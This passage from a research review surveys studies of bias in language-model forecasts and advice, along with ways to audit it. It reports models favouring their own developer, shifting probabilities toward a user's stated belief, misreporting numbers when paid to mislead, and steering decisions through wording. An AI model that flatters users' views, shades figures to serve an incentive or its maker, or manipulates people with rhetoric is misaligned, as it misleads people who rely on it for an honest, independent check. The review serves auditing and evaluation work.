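The answer to an investor's question could reasonably depend on the company, since the question is partly about that company. Betley and colleagues therefore also asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI with language models, after showing a sceptical tweet that merely tagged one of the companies. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic, which makes real differences between the companies a less convincing explanation for the bias. However, Betley and colleagues caution that the biases are often small and that they did not test high-stakes decisions. They also infer the models' preferences mainly from the bias itself, so the results are clearer evidence of a bias than of a goal behind it.

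Decision calibration would not have revealed this bias, because whether or not the bubble bursts, that one outcome cannot show whether 30% or 35% was right. Asking the same question repeatedly while changing only who stands to gain exposes the inconsistency without any outcomes, so it is a useful addition to an audit.

Models also shift their probabilities towards the user's stated opinion. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for seven long-range forecasts, such as the chance of a crewed Mars landing by 2040, with and without a line in which the user claimed expertise and expressed a belief. They measured each shift as a share of the largest shift possible in that direction, so a move from 40% to 55% counts as a quarter of the 60 points between 40% and 100%. DeepSeek's model moved about half the way towards the user's view, for believers and sceptics alike. Claude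 Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved 1–7% of the way towards believers and 22–34% towards sceptics. The researchers chose questions on which earlier tests had shown shifts, so these figures don't indicate how common the problem is. A model that does this follows the user's opinion more than it steers it, but it misleads a user who wants an independent check on a belief.

A more general bias could influence decisions without depending on anyone's interests. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models separately for the probability that a venture would succeed and that it would fail. For 14 models, the two probabilities added up to 4 to 17 points more than 100% on average, and for the other two, both Claude models, they added up to less than 100%. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a total above 100% as optimism, but a model that overrates whichever outcome the question names would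 produce the same result. The totals are therefore weak evidence of a preference for good news, and even weaker evidence of steering.

Other researchers give models an explicit reason to mislead. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tells a model a number that the user cannot see and pays it more if the user's guess is too high. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) puts models in Kamenica and Gentzkow's setting and measures how much they gain by choosing what to reveal. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) offers simulated payments to small models that read a position off a scale in an image. Only one of them, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, shows much evidence of misreporting beyond errors in reading the image. Experiments like these can show whether a model responds to a stated incentive, but that does not establish that a product has such an incentive and acts on it.

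A system can also steer users with its wording even when its probabilities are accurate. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports that models' language changed people's decisions in about 28% of cases on average, and changed them for the worse in about 3%. In a controlled comparison, the models' wording affected decisions even when the information was the same. A test that checks only the probability in a reply would miss this effect, so an auditor also needs to show people the whole reply and record what they decide.
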